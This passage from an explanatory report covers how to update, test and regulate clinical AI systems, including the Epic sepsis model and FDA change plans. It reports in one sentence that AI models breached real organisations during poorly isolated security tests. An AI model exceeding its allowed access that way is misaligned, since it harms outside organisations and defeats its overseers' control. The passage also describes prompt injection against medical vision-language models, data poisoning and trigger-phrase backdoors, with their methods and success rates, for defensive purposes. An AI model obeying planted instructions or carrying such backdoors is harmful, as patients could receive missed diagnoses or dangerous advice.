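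A hospital can get some of this information with less harm to patients by introducing the model one ward at a time, since the later wards show what happens without it. The comparison is fairer if the order is random. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) proposes a way to get more information from such a trial by using the untreated group to reweight the treated patients, so that data from both groups help to measure the model's performance.

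### Better on average, worse for some patients

Suppose a model is 80% accurate for all patients. An update raises its accuracy to 82% for 95% of patients but lowers it to 60% for a group that makes up the other 5%. Average accuracy rises to 80.9%, so the update passes a test that measures only the average.

One cause is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new cases overwrites what the model learned from older ones. If the vendor refits the deterioration model on data from a year with hardly any influenza, it may get worse at recognising influenza patients who are in danger. Guan and colleagues describe three kinds of remedy: mixing old cases into the new training data, penalising large changes to the model, and freezing parts of it. All three also preserve old patterns that may no longer hold, so they work against the update's purpose if medical practice has changed.

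A group can also lose out when an update adds information that only other patients have. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) used 78,475 past emergency department visits to compare two models that predicted, three hours after patients arrived, which of them the hospital would admit. One model used vital signs and other basic data. The updated model added laboratory results, which 83% of patients had by that point. Each model put the 20% of patients with the highest scores on an alert list.

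| Share on the alert list | Retrained without laboratory results | Updated with laboratory results | Updated, with separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All admitted patients | 35.9% | 38.4% | 38.1% |
| Admitted patients without laboratory results | 18.8% | 4.2% | 18.7% |

The update raised the AUROC from 0.767 to 0.802 and found more of the admitted patients overall. But of the 889 admitted patients without laboratory results in a typical test set, the number on the list fell from about 167 to 38. The share of such patients on the list fell similarly at a second hospital, from 22.6% to 4.9%.

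It is debatable whether this counts as an error. Doctors order tests for patients who worry them, so the model had learned, correctly, that untested patients are usually at lower risk. Hospitals admitted 22.7% of the untested patients in the first dataset. The updated model predicted 26.7% on average, much closer than the 33.9% predicted by the model without laboratory results. However, the updated model was slightly worse at ranking untested patients by risk. An alert may also be most useful for a patient nobody has tested yet, although Siddappa and colleagues say this needs a prospective study.

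Freezing the original model and adding a separate laboratory component did not solve the problem. The untested patients stayed in the same order relative to each other, but tested patients moved ahead of them, and the list included only 7.3% of the untested patients who were later admitted.

The successful remedy used separate thresholds for patients with and without laboratory results, without changing the model. This gave untested patients the same share of the list as before and barely reduced overall performance, but it did not help every group equally. The list included 11.7% of the Black patients without laboratory results who were admitted, compared with 14.2% before the update.

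Hospitals can keep a file of past cases with known outcomes, including rare conditions and small groups, and run every new version on it. A clinician then reviews the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. This general safeguard is cheap and needs no new labels. Some new errors are normal, so the clinician should check whether they are concentrated in one group. Hospitals should define those groups by missing data as well as by age, sex and race, because comparing average results by race would not have shown why untested patients were disappearing from the list.

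### Small losses that add up

A vendor usually has to show only that an update is not much worse than the version it replaces. If each update may lose two percentage points of sensitivity, ten updates can take a model from 90% to 70% without failing a single test. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, study this gradual decline, called *bio-creep*, a term from drug trials. In their framework, an update is acceptable if

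m_k(new) ≥ m_k(old) − ε_k for every measure k,

and the new version is better on at least one measure. Here m_k is the model's performance on measure k, such as sensitivity or specificity, and ε_k is the largest loss allowed.

The decline can still happen when every update must improve one measure. Feng and colleagues set ε at five points and simulated a vendor whose updates alternated between sensitivity and specificity, lowering one by 2.5 points and raising the other by 1.25. Every two updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. When the approval rule compared each update only with the latest approved version, both measures ended well below their starting values.

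Comparing each update with the original version sets a minimum level of performance. If the original had 90% sensitivity and updates may be at most two points worse than it, no version below 88% should pass. But the rule does not protect later improvements. If the vendor raises sensitivity to 96%, the next update can lose eight points and still pass. In a second simulation, in which the proposed updates alternately improved and declined, the rule did little better than approving every update.

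Comparing each update with every version approved so far prevented the steady decline in the first simulation and much of the fluctuation in the second. The rule also limits the total risk of bad approvals across a series of updates by making each test stricter, but stricter tests reject some good updates. In the second simulation, comparing each update with only the latest version gave the best average performance.

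These guarantees of error control also hold only if the distribution of patient data stays the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out this limitation of the earlier methods and develops rules for data whose distribution changes.

A small hospital cannot run a strict version of this test. Suppose the old and new versions are equally sensitive but disagree about 6% of deteriorating patients, each catching half of those. The table shows how many deteriorating patients the hospital needs for an 80% chance of confirming that the loss is within the limit, if the test has a 5% chance of wrongly approving an update whose loss is exactly at the limit.

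| Largest loss allowed | Cases needed | At 400 cases a year | At 30 cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 928 | 2.3 years | 31 years |
| 5 points | 148 | 4 to 5 months | 5 years |

A hospital with few cases can therefore run only a lenient test, which is also the kind that permits the most bio-creep. The vendor or a group of hospitals that pool their cases has to run the strict comparison. With little effort, the small hospital can ask the vendor for each version's results alongside those of the original and the best earlier version, all measured on the same recent patients. The vendor has to keep the old versions working to provide these results.

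### Why a test set wears out

Testing every version on the same cases saves labels, but the results become less trustworthy each time. With 200 cases, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about two points. Suppose a vendor builds 20 versions that are all 90% accurate and keeps the one with the highest score. If the versions' errors were independent, the winner would typically score about 94% but be no better than the others on new patients. Real versions make many of the same errors, so the exaggeration is usually smaller, but it grows as the vendor tries more versions.

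A developer can make the test set part of the training process without cheating. After seeing that version 7 failed on a few test patients with kidney disease, the developer will naturally adjust version 8 until it handles those patients.

Feng and colleagues avoid the problem by testing each proposal only on data collected afterwards, which means paying for new labels each time. Keeping two test sets is cheaper. The vendor can use an open set as often as it likes during development, while someone outside the development team holds a sealed set, uses it once per release and reports only whether the version passed. Even a pass-or-fail result reveals a little about the sealed set, so that set also needs fresh cases from time to time. An old test set remains useful for finding faults, because if a new version fails cases that the previous one handled correctly, the failure still needs an explanation.

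### Changes the hospital did not choose

Suppose the company that provides the language model for version 2 of the invented hospital's system replaces the model with a newer one that more readily treats phrases in nurses' notes, such as "not himself today", as signs of danger. Risk scores will rise and more patients will cross the 0.10 threshold, even if the hospital and the software vendor have changed nothing.

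Kellogg and colleagues warn that hospitals may not always know when a vendor updates a language model's parameters. An update can also improve a model in general but make it worse for a particular use. Guan and colleagues cite an evaluation in which GPT-4 became worse at following users' instructions over time, and they note that tuning a model for speed, safety or another aim can make it worse in other areas. Prompts are especially likely to work less well after an update because developers adjust them by trial and error to suit one model. The Taiwanese team that tightened its instructions after the model produced made-up body temperatures would have to test those instructions again with any successor.

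*Version pinning* means asking the supplier for one fixed version of the model instead of the latest. It takes little work if the supplier offers it, though the hospital may need the software vendor to arrange it. Pinning gives the hospital time to prepare for a change, but the supplier can eventually retire the pinned version. The contract should therefore state how much notice the hospital gets, how long the old and new versions will both be available, and who pays for retesting. A month's notice is too short if the hospital needs three months to compare the two versions.

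To detect unannounced changes, the hospital can run the same 50 invented nursing notes through the software every week. If about three answers usually differ from the previous week's, but fifteen differ one week, something has probably changed. Once set up, which takes a day or two, the check can run automatically, and the analyst needs to look only at unusual weeks.

### Trying a new version before relying on it

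The hospital can first run the old and new versions side by side. Both score every patient, but nurses see only the old version's alerts. Because both versions score the same patients, this comparison needs fewer cases than one between separate periods. Suppose the old version catches 90% of deteriorating patients and the new one 80%, with 12% caught only by the old version and 2% only by the new one. Detecting the difference takes about 85 cases, whereas comparing last year with this year takes 157 from each year. Collecting the 85 cases takes 11 weeks at 400 cases a year and nearly three years at 30.

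The comparison is biased towards the new version because nurses act only on the old version's alerts. Suppose 200 patients would deteriorate without a visit and each version flags 180 of them, 170 of whom are the same people. Treatment prevents deterioration in half of the patients flagged by the old version. The hospital then records 110 deteriorations, of which the old version flagged 90 and the new one 95. The measured sensitivities are 82% and 86%, although the versions are equally sensitive. Clinicians therefore need to review patients about whom the versions disagree, including those who were treated and recovered.

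In a *staged release*, the hospital installs the new version on one ward before the others. If a hospital has 33 deteriorating patients a month and the new version misses an extra 10% of them, switching every ward would lead to about three extra misses a month. Switching one ward with a tenth of the cases would lead to only one every three months. However, the fault would also take ten times as long to show up in the data, so a staged release works best for obvious faults, such as missing scores or far too many alerts. A vendor with many customers can limit the harm and still detect faults sooner by starting with a few hospitals and pooling their results. A small hospital could ask to be among the last to switch, provided that the earlier hospitals have similar patients and the vendor shares what it learns.

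*Rollback* means going back to the previous version. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that each update have a rollback plan, a responsible person to approve it, and records of what changed. The rollback plan has to cover more than the model. If the invented hospital went back to version 1, it would also have to restore the old threshold and start subtracting the constant from lactate readings again.

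The table gives rough assumptions, not measurements, of the work each step would take at a hospital with 400 cases a year.

| Step | Approximate work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | One day a year to check terms and retirement dates | The supplier can retire the version |
| Side-by-side running | Two days to set up, then 11 hours to review disagreements | The old version's alerts change the outcomes |
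| Staged release | An hour a week per ward while two versions are in use | Subtle faults take longer to detect |
| Rollback | Half a day a year to rehearse, plus record-keeping at each update | It fails if the old version is no longer available |

The review takes 11 hours if the versions disagree about 3% of the 4,250 patients scored during the comparison and each record takes five minutes to review. Written output takes longer to compare because two versions can word every document differently. Reading 191 summaries from each version, at five minutes apiece, would take about 32 hours.

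If the supplier has already withdrawn the old model, the hospital cannot roll back and needs its fallback. Kellogg and colleagues warn that staff who rely on language models can lose skills, which makes it harder to switch off a failing model. They recommend regular practice without AI.

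## Repeated adversarial testing and its cost

So far, every failure at the invented hospital has been an accident. The new lactate machine read slightly high for every patient, and nobody picked the reading that would do the most harm. An opponent who wants a system to fail would pick deliberately, and can try many inputs, keep one that works, use it repeatedly and share it with others. A flaw that chance would expose once in a million cases can then affect every case the opponent cares about.

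To assess accidental faults, the hospital needs the average failure rate among its ordinary patients. That average is a poor guide to the risk from attacks, which depends on how badly the system fails on the worst input that somebody could find and deliver.

Whether a hospital should spend scarce hours on repeated adversarial testing is a fair question. Banks face fraudsters every day, but most of the evidence of attacks on medical AI comes from experiments. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight attack scenarios and describes them as projections, not documented incidents. Accidental changes, however, are certain to happen.

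Adversarial testing is most justified where outsiders can influence the inputs. Few people can alter the inputs to version 1 of the hospital's model, which are numbers from the laboratory and the wards. Version 2 also takes nurses' notes, which may include text pasted from a referral letter or a patient's message.

### How attacks reach a model

An attacker can *manipulate an input*, for example by changing an image too slightly for a radiologist to notice but enough to change the model's answer. In *prompt injection*, the attacker instead hides an instruction in a document, and a language model may follow it as if the user had written it. An attacker can also *poison the training data* by adding false or altered examples, so that the model learns the errors in them.

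Attacks that use manipulated inputs or hidden instructions happen while the system is in use, so a hospital can test for them on the finished product. Poisoning happens earlier, possibly at a company the hospital has never dealt with. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that hidden instructions are often the more pressing risk for tools that retrieve documents or act on their own.

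### Hidden instructions in cancer images

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested four general-purpose models that accept both images and text. They used one image from each of 18 patients with confirmed cancer, with three images of each of six types, including CT scans, ultrasound and photographs of skin. They asked each model to describe the images with and without an added instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. They placed the instruction in the accompanying text, in the image itself or in the image before it.

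| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Some of the instructions were in tiny or faint lettering that a person would easily overlook. These worked about as well as instructions in large, clear lettering against GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint lettering was less effective against the two Claude models. With faint lettering, Claude 3 Opus missed 14% of cancers, fewer than with no attack, which suggests that the figures for individual conditions are noisy.

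The researchers also tried three defences: a prompt demanding ethical behaviour, a second copy of the model that checked the first one's answer, and both together. All three failed for three of the models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical prompt cut the share of successful attacks from 65% to 28%.

The study's 594 attacks reused the same 18 images, so they are much weaker evidence than attacks on 594 patients would be. Every image showed a visible cancer, so the study could not measure whether an attack can make a healthy organ look diseased. The models date from 2024 and missed 17% to 41% of conspicuous cancers even without an attack, so no hospital should have relied on them for diagnosis. The study shows that the attack works on several models and types of image, but not how often it would succeed today.

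The problem persisted in later models. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated 216 conversations between patients and commercial language models. Injected instructions succeeded in 94.4% of trials overall and in 91.7% of trials with the most dangerous scenarios, which included recommending thalidomide during pregnancy.

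### A few false articles among billions of words

In January 2025, Alber and colleagues at New York University published a study of poisoned medical language models in *Nature Medicine*. They started from The Pile, a public text collection that developers often use for training, and chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. TechSpot reports that they had GPT-3.5 write convincing false articles, then replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on a field with these articles. Models trained on the altered text gave more harmful answers about both the targeted topics and other medical subjects.

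The team then reduced the dose, in one test replacing one million of 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or 0.001%, with misinformation about vaccines. That took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate, according to a passage from the study quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. Harmful content rose by 4.8%. Published summaries don't make clear whether this is a relative increase or a rise of 4.8 percentage points, which is an important difference.

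The poisoned models scored as well as unpoisoned ones on five standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital that chose a model by those scores would have had no warning that it was poisoned.

The researchers also built a screen that checks medical statements in a model's output against a database of established relations between diseases, drugs and other concepts. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports 91.9% recall and 81.3% precision for the screen. It therefore misses about one harmful passage in twelve, and nearly one in five of its alarms is false. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, describes the screen as easy to run on consumer-grade hardware. That would suit a small hospital, but someone must update the database as medical knowledge changes.

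Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. This assumes that the number of articles needed grows in proportion to the amount of training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that this assumption did not hold for a different attack. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were too few.

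Producing gibberish after a trigger is a much simpler fault than spreading plausible misinformation, so the figure of 250 may not apply to medical falsehoods. In both studies, the researchers also put the poisoned text directly into the training data. A real attacker would have to publish it online and hope the developer collected it and did not filter it out. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a planted fault.

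Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise medical AI. They estimate that hospitals would typically take 6 to 12 months to notice, based on their own scenarios rather than real attacks. They worry most about insiders who enter data as part of their job. Each time a hospital retrains a model on its own records, these insiders have a new opportunity to poison it. Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing several different models to expose a poisoned one, but they have not tested this defence or calculated its cost.

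### Attacking a model while training it

*Adversarial training* makes a model more resistant to manipulated inputs by including them in its training. The process has five steps:

1. Take a batch of training cases with known labels.
2. Calculate which small change to each input would increase the model's error most, and move the input slightly in that direction.
3. Repeat this K times, keeping the total change within a limit ε.
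4. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce its error on the altered cases.
5. Move to the next batch.

In mathematical form, the aim is to find parameters θ that solve

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here x is an input, y its label, δ the change to the input, f_θ the model and L its error. The inner maximum is the largest error an attacker can cause by changing the input within the limit. The outer minimum is the lowest average of these errors over the training cases that the developer can reach by adjusting the model. Ordinary training leaves out the maximum and minimises the average error on unchanged inputs.

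Each attack step requires a calculation through the whole network, which takes about as much computing as updating the parameters. Training with K attack steps per update therefore takes roughly K + 1 times as much computing as training without them, or about eight times as much for seven steps.

In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) measured this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

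| Training method | Minutes | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 780 | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, 7 steps | 5,418 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| "Free" adversarial, 8 repeats | 785 | 86.0% | 46.8% |

"Adversarial Training for Free!" introduced a method that uses each calculation twice, once to update the model and once to strengthen the attack. It trains on each batch several times in a row so that the attack can build up, and makes fewer passes through the data to compensate.

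A year later, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in *Fast is better than free* that a single attack step could work nearly as well if it started from a small random change. They trained a model with 45% accuracy under attack in six minutes, compared with about 80 hours for the original multi-step method. Most of the time saved came from techniques that speed up training in general. With the same techniques, the seven-step method took 69 minutes and reached 51% accuracy under attack, while the single-step method took 12 minutes and reached 46%.

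The single-step method can also fail in a way that tests on ordinary images don't reveal. When Wong and colleagues made the attack step too large, the model was still 86% accurate on ordinary images, but its accuracy under a strong attack was zero. They call this *catastrophic overfitting*, because the model has adapted to one narrow kind of attack.

Researchers still use these shortcuts. For example, *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses the 2019 "free" method to reduce computation. The accuracy figures from 2019 and 2020 show what a developer may have to give up, though they are not today's limits. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, seven-step training lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 95% to about 87%. On a harder set with 100 categories, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 79% to 60%.

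That exchange is worthwhile only if attacks are common enough. With the CIFAR-10 figures, the seven-step model makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 14% of inputs are attacks. If errors caused by attacks do ten times as much harm as ordinary errors, the threshold falls to about 1.7%. Few hospital systems are likely to face attacks that often, but a payment system might.

Adversarial training with seven attack steps takes eight times as much computing as ordinary training. If the vendor's risk model at the invented hospital normally takes an hour to train on tables of laboratory values, the increase to eight hours is no obstacle. The same increase is a problem for a large image model that already takes weeks to train. Each retraining requires the extra computing again, so ten adversarial retrainings use as much as 80 ordinary ones.

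The hospital and the vendor rent the language model and cannot retrain it, so its supplier would have to. Training a model to withstand small changes in an image also does not protect it against hidden instructions, or against someone entering lactate in the wrong unit.

### What a clean test result proves

Suppose the hospital runs n randomly chosen notes through version 2 and finds no dangerous output. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of n clean results would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The hospital can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of

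p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

The table assumes that a person needs two minutes to review each output and that the hospital produces one output a year for each of 20,000 patients.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Hours of review | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 | 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 | 2 |

A thousand hours is more than half a full-time post. If the reviewers find even one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7 / n, and the hospital needs 47,000 trials to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. Showing that self-driving vehicles are safe takes enormous mileages for the same statistical reason.

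The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what the system will meet in use. Thirty thousand variations on 50 notes do not meet that condition, and Clusmann and colleagues' 594 attacks do not represent 594 patients. The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure. If they miss a third at random, the bound becomes 4.5 / n.

### Why the bound fails against an opponent

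Even a perfect random test measures how often the system fails on typical inputs, not on the inputs an opponent would choose. A model with a planted trigger phrase could fail every time it appears and still pass 30,000 random trials, because no ordinary note contains the phrase.

Attackers also have an advantage in searching for weaknesses, because they need only one, while testers have to find and fix them all. If 1 in 10,000 of the inputs that an attacker might try causes a dangerous output, a tester or an attacker who tries 30,000 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Once an attacker finds an input that works reliably, they can use it every time, so the rate of 1 in 10,000 no longer describes the danger.

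Attackers also do better than random guessing because they can learn from each attempt. The calculation in step 2 of adversarial training is this kind of search, and it reduced the ordinary CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 95% to zero. Wong and colleagues list several published defences that seemed to work until other researchers tried stronger attacks.

An adversarial test that finds no weaknesses shows only that particular testers found none with the time, methods and access they had. Forty hours of such testing is much weaker evidence of safety if the tester could see only the software's screen than if the tester could inspect the model. A useful test report therefore states the testers' hours, methods and access. A failed test is easier to interpret, because one reproducible attack proves that a weakness exists.

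### Testing again after an update

A test result applies only to the version tested. If the supplier replaces the language model in version 2, the 30,000 trials are no longer a sample of how the system behaves, so the hospital can't keep relying on the bound. Repeating the full test every month would take 12,000 hours a year, or more than six full-time posts.

A new test is required only after a *material* update, which is one that could change what the system produces or what an attacker could do with it. A new model, a rewritten prompt or a new source of documents is material, while a new colour scheme is not. Allowing the system to place orders instead of drafting them is also material, even if the model stays the same, because a successful attack could then do more harm.

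The hospital can reduce the work by adding its trials to the file of past cases that it runs on every new version. If a risk model's output changes in 5% of 30,000 cases, reviewers need to check only 1,500, which takes 50 hours. The saving is much smaller for written output.

The file can also include past attacks, but they exploit the old version's weaknesses, so a new version that resists all of them may still have others. The hospital or vendor has to set aside some time to search for new weaknesses after each material update.

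### Staff, software, shared tests and outside testers

The cost of testing depends mostly on who judges the outputs. In the Taiwanese handover system that Chen and colleagues studied, the language model cost about two cents per note. At that price, producing 30,000 notes for a test costs $600. Having staff review them costs $50,000 if staff time is worth $50 an hour.

| Method | Main cost | Covers well | Tends to miss | Skill the hospital needs |
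|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | $1.67 per output, at two minutes each | Local templates and faults that matter on the wards | Attacks the staff have never met | Clinical knowledge and some security training |
| Automated testing | About two cents per output, plus set-up and checks on the grading | Thousands of variations on known attacks | New kinds of attack and subtle clinical harm | Programming, with a clinician to check the grades |
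| Shared test suite | Charges for running the model | Comparisons between versions and vendors | Local data, and faults that developers have tuned the model to hide | Enough to run the suite and interpret the scores |
| Outside testers | A negotiated fee, plus staff time to arrange access | Attacks that have worked elsewhere | Local practice and later updates | Enough to define the task and act on the findings |

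The prices in the table are illustrations based on the Taiwanese charges and the assumed value of staff time.

Automated grading seems likely to reduce the cost of testing. Suppose a second language model grades the outputs, also at two cents each, but misses a third of failures at random. The hospital can make up for this by running 45,000 trials instead of 30,000, for a total charge of still only $1,800. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of outputs, staff need another 15 hours to review them.

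Repeated testing relies on the assumption that the grader misses failures at random, which may not hold. If the grader always accepts a wrong dose of a rarely used drug, for instance, more trials will not help, and only a clinician who checks the outputs it passed can find the error. Another reason for caution is that, in Clusmann and colleagues' study, a second copy of the same model did not reliably catch attacks that had worked on the first.

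Shared test suites spread the cost of writing tests over many users, but they are weaker because developers and attackers can study them. Outside testers are most useful for a new system or a major change, since a hospital that tests twice a year would struggle to keep its own security specialist busy.

All of these tests need a copy of the system that cannot reach live records or other organisations. In 2026, badly isolated tests reached real organisations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

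Testing the best AI models is becoming more expensive, even as the price of a given level of performance falls. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with results from benchmarks in science questions, competition mathematics and programming. The price of reaching a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. But the price of running the best model available rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models became larger and produced much longer reasoning. Running the programming benchmark on some models now costs thousands of dollars.

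These estimates are rough. For programming, the data are consistent with no fall in price, and the trend for the best models on each benchmark is based on only five to seven record-setting models. If the estimates applied to the hospital's $600 test, the same test a year later would cost $60 to $120 for a model of the same quality, or $1,800 to $10,800 for the best one. After two years, testing the best model could cost from $5,400 to $194,000. The top of that range is unlikely because short clinical notes probably don't need such long reasoning. For a hospital content with today's quality, staff time will remain the main cost.

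Gundlach and colleagues found that suppliers hardly ever changed the price of an existing proprietary model, so a hospital benefits from falling prices only by switching to a different model. If the Taiwanese hospitals found one of the same quality at a fifth to a tenth of the price, they would save roughly $20,000 a year in charges. But switching is a material update, and a full review of 30,000 new outputs would cost $50,000 in staff time.

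## Medicine: approving systems that change and running them with few staff

Much clinical software is legally a medical device, so a vendor that has built and tested a better version may still need a regulator's permission to release it. Regulators have reason to be careful. A medical error harms a particular person, and better results for later patients do not make up for it. The correct diagnosis may not be known for weeks, or doctors may never agree on it. Clinicians can trust alerts too much or stop reading them, and a model that works in one hospital can fail in another. American hospitals had all of these problems with one model for predicting sepsis.

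### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment can save the patient. In 2018 the records vendor Epic released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. Epic had developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

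Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, reports that the AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's fact sheet. A summary by Patient Safety Solutions adds that the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

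Even correct alerts often came too late to matter, because doctors had already started antibiotics or did so within three hours. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged 183 who did not get antibiotics in time. It flagged 18% of all 38,455 stays, or about 6,900, so staff would have had to look into roughly 38 flagged patients to find one whom the alert might have helped.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. One difficulty is that doctors have no single accepted definition of sepsis, as an Epic spokesperson said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured how much the definition matters. They ran the second version of Epic's model silently in one hospital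 system and checked the same 198,494 encounters against three definitions.

| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |

A hospital that changed its sepsis definition from Sepsis-3 to SEP-1 while installing an update would see the model's AUROC rise by 0.05 even if the update did nothing.

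The usual way of computing Sepsis-3 from records also requires doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated. If the model misses these patients too, those misses do not appear in its results.

Version 1, whose inputs included antibiotic orders, also seems to have picked up doctors' suspicions. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 hospitalised adults, which found that the model looked accurate mainly after patients had received tests or treatment. Its accuracy was 87% over the whole stay but 62% on earlier data alone, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny*. A high score would often have reflected a colleague's suspicion rather than independently confirming it.

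The Epic sepsis model's performance varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests of version 1 with AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

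### What changed after 2021

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different type of model and the Sepsis-3 definition, and hospitals can fit it to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, all of which had fitted version 2 to their own patients. Version 2 was better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1.

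False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by version 2 had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours. Hiding repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate, so staff may still learn to ignore them.

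The score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. The 60% excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because the model is unreliable without one. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so the model caught about 42% of all cases there.

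The comparison may make version 2 look better than it is. Nurses and doctors saw its alerts while version 1 ran in the background, and an alert can prompt the cultures and antibiotics that make a patient count as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, so a large distortion is unlikely.

It is less clear how far ahead of doctors the new version is. At the four systems, the AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when counting only scores from before a doctor first ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. At the hospitals that Dutta and colleagues studied, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when counting only scores from before the first lactate order. Neither study tested whether the model saves lives.

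In August 2025, nearly three years after releasing version 2, Epic reported that 95 organisations used it and more than 100 still used version 1. Nobody has published why those organisations stayed with version 1, but switching takes work. Dutta and colleagues had to match version 2's inputs to local records and train it on about 250,000 encounters, which a small hospital would take many years to accumulate.

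### The three parts of a change plan

A significant change to software that the FDA has authorised as a medical device has traditionally required a new application. A *predetermined change control plan*, or PCCP, lets the manufacturer get certain changes approved in advance. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides a plan into three parts, which the agency reviews together with the device. The last column shows what a vendor might write for the invented hospital's deterioration model.

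| Part | What it contains | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The changes the manufacturer intends to make | Refit the model once a year on newer records, with the same inputs and purpose |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change | Test on 1,000 sealed cases of deterioration, allow a loss of at most two points of sensitivity against version 1, and give hospitals a month's notice |
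| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls the risks | Successful treatment may teach the model to underrate some patients, so exclude or mark patients treated after an alert |

The first part defines which changes are covered. This plan would cover the yearly refit but not the invented hospital's version 2, which reads nurses' notes with a rented language model. The vendor would have to apply again for that change.

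The protocol matters most, because a list of planned changes protects patients only if a bad version can fail the test. The vendor has to choose the test cases, the measures and the largest acceptable loss before it knows how the new version performs. Otherwise it could pick whichever measure happened to improve.

The impact assessment matters most when changes interact. A new threshold and a new training set may each be harmless, yet together they could remove a group of patients from the alert list.

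### Fibresolve, from version 1 to version 2

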